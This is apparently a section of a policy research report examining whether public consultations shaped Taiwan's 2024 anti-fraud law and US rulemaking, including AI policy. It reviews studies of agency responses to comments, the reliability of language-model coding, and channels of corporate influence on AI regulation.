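The cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill on 9 May 2024, and parliament passed it on 12 July. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes the duties the law places on Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE. The table compares the main duties with the assembly's published results and earlier policy.

| Duty under the 2024 Act | Assembly's published results | Earlier policy |
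|---|---|---|
| Verify and disclose who places and pays for advertisements | No question | Verification compulsory for investment advertisements under a 2023 law |
| Say when an advertisement contains an AI-made likeness of a person | 89.7% wanted labels on AI-generated content | No clear precedent in Taiwan |
| Remove suspected scams within 24 hours of an official notice | No question | Same deadline for investment advertisements |
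| Share liability for victims' losses after failing to act on known scams | No question | Unclear |
| Appoint a legal representative in Taiwan | No question, but members asked how to punish foreign companies | Similar rule in the EU |

The fourth row is unclear because Tang mentioned, in an undated conversation, a law passed "a couple of months ago" that made platforms pay when they ignored warnings. This could be the 2023 law or the 2024 one.

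The bill's clause on labelling AI-made likenesses is the closest match. In its report on the assembly, the ministry called this clause "in line with public expectations", but it wrote only that the bill corresponded to what members and companies had said, not that the members had caused it.

### Testing Tang's claim

The assembly could have influenced Taiwan's dedicated fraud law. According to Lo (2024), the cabinet called ministries together in early April to draft it, so officials could have had the assembly's results while they worked. Tang argues that the results convinced parliament by showing public will. That could have mattered, because the governing party had lost its majority in January and needed opposition votes.

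The opposition needed little convincing, though. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that two weeks before the assembly, an opposition legislator, Lu Ming-che, complained to Tang that scam cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023 and that the ministry had failed to curb them. Tang replied by asking parliament to quickly pass an amended law on electronic signatures. The ministry was also already arranging to take over regulation of large advertising platforms.

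By then Tang's Ministry of Digital Affairs had settled on its preferred remedy, announcing on 29 February that it would promote checks of digital signatures before advertisements appear. The Justice Ministry, which drafted the package of bills, described the package as a way to carry out the government's existing anti-fraud plan (Ministry of Justice, *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章*, 2024).

Internal Meta documents, described in a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), suggest why the rule expanded from investment advertisements to all advertisements. Under the 2023 law, regulators told Meta to verify financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. When Meta still hadn't satisfied them, they demanded that it verify all advertisers. These events could explain the expansion without any influence from the assembly.

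Public anger was also rising independently of the assembly. Around the time the cabinet approved the bill, a woman wrote on Facebook that Taiwan was "a scammer's heaven" after her 76-year-old father signed away a house worth NT$30 million (about $920,000) to a scammer, and her post set off a wide debate, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

The law also addressed a narrow question. Verifying advertisers means checking who is behind an advertisement, not whether its content is true, and almost nobody defends a swindler's right to anonymity. If the ministry had asked the assembly about verification, members would very likely have supported it. They worried about the harder problem of how the government could judge the truth of AI-made content without suppressing free speech. The Act largely avoids this problem by dealing only with fraud in paid advertisements.

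The assembly probably strengthened ministers' case for labelling deepfakes. Tang goes further and presents the advertiser checks as a response to the deliberation. This comes close to legitimizing the checks after the fact, because the ministry had announced its plan before the members met and does not appear to have polled them on it.

### Scam advertisements since the law

The duty to verify advertisers took effect on 1 January 2025, five months after the Act came into force. Reuters found that Meta's staff expected fines for ignoring the rules to exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, which gave Meta a strong reason to comply.

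Actual fines have been small. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $34,000) over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. By the end of the year Meta had paid or owed about $590,000 for four violations.

The ministry told Reuters that stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96 per cent and those impersonating someone by 94 per cent. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Both findings can be right, because the ministry's figures cover a year in which it also scanned Meta's platform with its own AI system and opened a portal for reporting scams. The law's identity checks may therefore explain only part of the decline.

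A regulator's count can also understate how many scam advertisements a platform carries. In Japan, Meta worked out which searches officials were likely to run in its public ad library, then ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams officials would have found. Reuters did not report that Meta did this in Taiwan, but a ministry that relies on scanning the platform should also have a second measure, such as victims' losses.

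Tang calls the problem "all but solved in Taiwan", but legislators raised the penalties for fraud in December 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. This figure doesn't show how many people saw scam advertisements, since a rise in removals can mean better detection or more scams.

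Blocking advertisements in Taiwan moved some of the harm abroad. According to Meta's documents, its system showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. The assembly was drawn from Taiwan's phone numbers, so it had no members who could speak for those users.

### An earlier consultation with no bill behind it

In 2023 the same ministry consulted the public on generative AI, though it was not preparing a bill. It combined an online discussion with workshops on 26 August and 2 September, to which it invited interested parties instead of choosing participants by lot, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*.

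Tang told the companies in April 2024 that the results had become a guiding document for training TAIDE, a Taiwanese language model built on Meta's Llama. So the consultation had a practical use, but only for requests that a model's developers could carry out. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, one of the participants' three main concerns was whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI saves. Training a chatbot differently can't settle that, and the ministry responsible for the workshops does not set labour law.

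## What studies across many consultations show

Comparing the drafts from a single forum can show who gained from it, but not whether that result is typical. Studies of hundreds or thousands of consultations can show how often advice changes a text and whose advice changes it. Most of these studies use written comments on US federal rules, because agencies publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule.

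These studies suggest that agencies do change rules after reading comments, though they reject more advice than they accept. The evidence that companies win more often than others is mixed. On AI, researchers have found that the main US policy plan resembles what companies wanted, but they have not found that the companies' submissions were the reason.

### How often US agencies accept advice

The largest study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Language models did most of the coding because there was too much text for any team to read.

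1. A model split each rule into provisions, meaning single requirements or permissions, such as a duty on employers to report something.
2. Software grouped near-identical comments, so that a mass campaign did not count thousands of times, and a model split the comments into separate claims.
3. A model picked out the agency's replies to comments from the text of each final rule.
4. Software linked claims to provisions and replies to comments. A model then checked the likely links and judged whether the agency had agreed and whether the commenter's wording had entered the rule.

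| Agency's reply | Share of answered comments | How often the comment's wording entered the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 25% | 74% |
| Partly agreed | 11% | 53% |
| Disagreed | 35% | 2.6% |
| Only acknowledged the comment, or gave no clear answer | 29% | 2.5% where it acknowledged the comment |

Agencies answered only about 18 per cent of all comments, but campaigns that send near-identical comments distort that figure. A dispute over internet regulation at the Federal Communications Commission drew 25 million comments, many of them from campaigns. When the researchers counted each group of near-identical comments once, the share answered ranged from 27 to 87 per cent across agencies.

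The study found that when agencies modified a provision, the final text used the words of 10.8 per cent of the comments linked to it and paraphrased another 11.8 per cent. When agencies added a provision, the final text used the words of 26 per cent of the linked comments and paraphrased another 32 per cent.

But these rates cover only provisions that changed. In the rules the researchers could compare, agencies kept about 80,000 proposed provisions as they were, dropped about 70,000 and modified only about 12,500. The wording figures therefore leave out anyone who asked for a change to one of the 80,000 and did not get it.

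Tran and colleagues report that Love used an older method, examining agencies' citations of comments, to study 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. The two studies count different things, but in both, roughly a third of the comments that agencies discussed had some success.

### How far to trust the coding

In *DOCKET*, people checked a sample of 50 of the models' labels at each of eleven steps and found 95 per cent correct overall. They confirmed only 80 per cent of 51 cases in which a model had found a commenter's words in the rule. If that error rate holds throughout, the true figures are nearer 9 and 21 per cent, not counting any cases the model missed.

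The linking software also worked unevenly. At six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, it scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the researchers had very few examples to test it on there. About 29 per cent of comments yielded no usable text.

A second study, Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), examined 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mostly ones that had attracted a lot of attention. By the study's software count, the agency dropped fewer than 2 per cent of its proposed provisions, whereas the *DOCKET* totals imply about 43 per cent across all agencies. The EPA sample isn't typical, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from differences in how the programs decide whether two sentences are the same provision.

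Fan and Yao then recoded 116 heavily discussed provisions by hand, without seeing the software's classifications. The software had classed 58 of them as lightly edited, but the researchers agreed on only 15. Replacing "within 30 days" with "within 300 days" hardly alters a sentence, so software that measures similarity may treat it as a small edit, even though it is a large change for a company that has to meet the deadline.

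Errors may also be more common for some senders than for others. Spangher and colleagues asked several models of this kind to write comments on proposed rules. Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions. About 60 per cent of the claims by GPT-5-mini, which also did much of the coding, were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's claims. Recognising an argument is easier than inventing one, so these results don't prove that the model misread the unions, but they are a reason to check the coding separately for each type of sender.

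The same risk exists inside government, where at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments. If a tool summarises 100,000 comments mainly as procedural objections, the official writing the rule could miss a safety complaint.

### Do companies win more often?

*A Bias Towards Business?*, the classic 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not other groups, and the effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

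Earlier studies had found little sign of this. Tran and colleagues cite Golden's 1998 work and a 2002 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They read later research with more data as mostly supporting the claim that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence.

Fan and Yao's results fit that claim less well. Across their sample, the EPA revised 69 per cent of the provisions that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the others. But when they compared provisions within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Comments may therefore cluster on rules that an agency was going to rewrite anyway.

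Whether commenters supported or opposed a provision also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62 per cent of the provisions that someone had opposed and 68 per cent of those that someone had supported. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 per cent of all provisions, so most revisions were to provisions that nobody in the sample had asked to change. Likely causes are White House review, lawsuits and agency staff changing their minds.

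Fan and Yao also found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87 per cent of the lightly edited provisions, but on only 57 per cent of those that changed in substance. If the categories were reliable, this would count against the view that organised interests get the big changes. But the public data don't show organisations' names, so the researchers inferred the sender's type from the title of each comment, and "organisation" includes charities as well as oil companies. Under a stricter rule, organisations were in the majority on only four provisions, too few for any conclusion.

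Companies may start with an advantage because they write about what agencies have to consider. In *DOCKET*, 63 per cent of industry's claims were mainly about costs and other economic effects, and 67 per cent of law firms' claims were about legal authority. An agency has to show that it has weighed the costs of a major rule, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's powers. Unions wrote most about safety, while individuals' claims were spread across the environment, health, fairness and many other subjects.

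In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner called one version of this advantage "information capture", meaning that firms can dominate a process by filling the record with technical material. Spangher and colleagues think their data confirm the theory. The data show that companies and law firms write in the terms agencies must answer, but not that agencies then yielded to them, because the headline rates of agreement combine all senders.

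### Who writes to governments about AI

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 written comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten agencies, and found little sign of information capture. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

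Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them. Of all the citations commenters made to their own material, 55 per cent came from just 38 commenters, ten of which were companies.

These figures measure how much evidence was supplied, not its effect on regulators. They can also miss evidence, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything and may give officials its best evidence in a private meeting. The researchers excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and included only consultations that led to some government response.

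Several studies have examined the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The president had called for the plan in a January order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House then asked for comments and received 10,068.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by sender and outlook. It classified 16 as coming from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology firms and investors, and 9,318 from civil society. It discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague.

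The civil society figure is very high, but the category includes individuals, governments, trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by a professional association for privacy specialists, counted only about 755 comments from organisations and academics, and found that the vast majority of comments came from individuals. Two language models agreed on the sender's type about 99 per cent of the time, but that doesn't fix a category that puts a bank and a civil rights group together.

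Discarding comments without useful policy input also affected the result. One such comment gave no policy detail but clearly expressed an opinion, rejecting any place for AI in America's future and calling it a "huckster scam".

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to find the main topics in the comments and compared them with the final plan. Individuals worried most about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

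That is a real gap between the plan and the people who commented, but the president had chosen the theme of American leadership before anyone commented. Companies may have been echoing his order, and the people who wrote the plan would have followed it anyway.

In an analysis of the same consultation, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that developers of the most advanced models focused on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

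Grouping responses by type of sender hides disagreements within each group. Carvão and colleagues note that Anthropic wanted mandatory testing of models for national security risks, whereas Meta and OpenAI mainly warned against a patchwork of state rules. Lake (2026), a master's thesis on the EU's 2020 consultation, found that disagreements followed differences in belief that cut across industry and civil society. An average "industry position" may therefore not match any actual company's view.

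Who answers also varies a great deal by country. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three national consultations on AI. Australia's drew responses from 161 individuals, 36 per cent of respondents, and 106 firms. In another, 42 of 73 respondents were academics and only three were civil society organisations. The study attributes such differences partly to how each government publicised its request, so officials' choices about publicity can influence the balance of opinion they receive.

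There is less research on appointed bodies. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the reports of AI committees set up by US states and found that industry appeared to have the most central role in most of them, followed by government and academia. New Jersey's report recommended public engagement and priority for underserved communities, but listed its contributors as members of state government, academia and the private sector.

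### What insiders say about company influence

Interviews can cover what happens before a consultation opens. The channels of influence that experts described to Wei and colleagues mostly lie outside formal comments.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies publish voluntary safety commitments, which then become the starting point for regulation |
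| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power that universities lack |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models or training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians defer to well-known executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies shape news coverage that officials and voters see |

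Only one interviewee mentioned flooding officials with information, the form of capture Wagner described. Another thought some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards, which is also suspected in the case of the European committee.

The interviewers showed people a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect which channels the table listed. The counts also don't measure how strong a channel is. Ten people may have noticed research funding because it is public, while a decisive phone call might be known only to two people who weren't interviewed.

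One interviewee recalled that a top aide to Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums. This doesn't show that the former aide arranged for the company to have two.

The main successor to this study uses news reports instead of interviews. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched articles published around large international AI events for known techniques of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, reports that they identified 27 patterns and likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

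News reports are easier to check than anonymous interviews. But they include only the attempts at influence that journalists noticed, and journalists covering a summit are more likely to notice a chief executive's speech than a trade association's letter about a definition. Neither study can show how often the attempts succeeded.

### Resources, evidence or prior agreement

A study might find that an agency accepted more requests from companies than from unions. The companies may have had more money for lawyers and repeated submissions, which would be a reason to fund other groups. They may have supplied better evidence, which might be a sign of a healthy process. Or the officials may have agreed with them from the start, which would mean that the consultation had little to do with the result.

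An invented example shows how prior agreement can produce the whole gap. An agency receives 100 requests from companies and 100 from unions. Before reading them, its staff privately note which changes they already favour. They later accept half of the requests that match their notes and a tenth of the rest, whoever sent them.

| | Companies | Unions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the staff already favoured | 70 | 20 |
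| Accepted (half) | 35 | 10 |
| Other requests | 30 | 80 |
| Accepted (a tenth) | 3 | 8 |
| Total accepted | 38 | 18 |

Companies succeeded about twice as often (38 against 18), even though the staff treated both sides identically after opening the letters. A researcher who has only the comments and the final rule can't tell this agency from one that gives in to lawyers.

Fan and Yao compared provisions within the same rule, which eliminates the possibility that companies just comment on rules where the agency is more willing to make concessions. The comparison doesn't show what officials thought about each provision beforehand.

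Only a record made before the requests arrived can show that. The AI Office's note on discrimination in the second draft of the EU code is one example. Such records are rare, so a study of thousands of rules can't depend on finding them.

A change of government offers another test. If a union sends an agency much the same request, with the same evidence, under two presidents and succeeds only under the first, neither its resources nor its evidence can explain the difference. The ten years of data in *DOCKET* cover four presidencies, so researchers could follow organisations that comment repeatedly from one presidency to the next. They would have to account for new presidents also choosing which rules to propose.

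Researchers can test the value of evidence by asking specialists to rate each submission without knowing who sent it, then comparing requests with equal ratings. Counting citations is a poor substitute, since a comment can cite 50 weak sources. In a survey of 115 former EPA officials that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, but people seldom admit in surveys that hospitality swayed them.

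Resources are the easiest of the three to study by experiment. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked people to draft public comments with and without help from a language model, and found that the help made writing significantly easier. They did not study the officials who read the comments. A government could test the effect on officials' decisions by offering drafting help to a randomly chosen half of the small organisations that want to answer a real consultation. If that half had more of its requests accepted, resources would be the cause, because the help was assigned at random.

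None of these designs fully captures the channel of influence that Wei's interviewees named most often. If companies spent the two years before a consultation persuading officials that regulation would let China take the lead, those officials would sincerely agree with them when the consultation opened. A study that started then would record prior agreement and find no company influence. Detecting that influence would require records of who met whom, and about what, from well before anyone published a draft.
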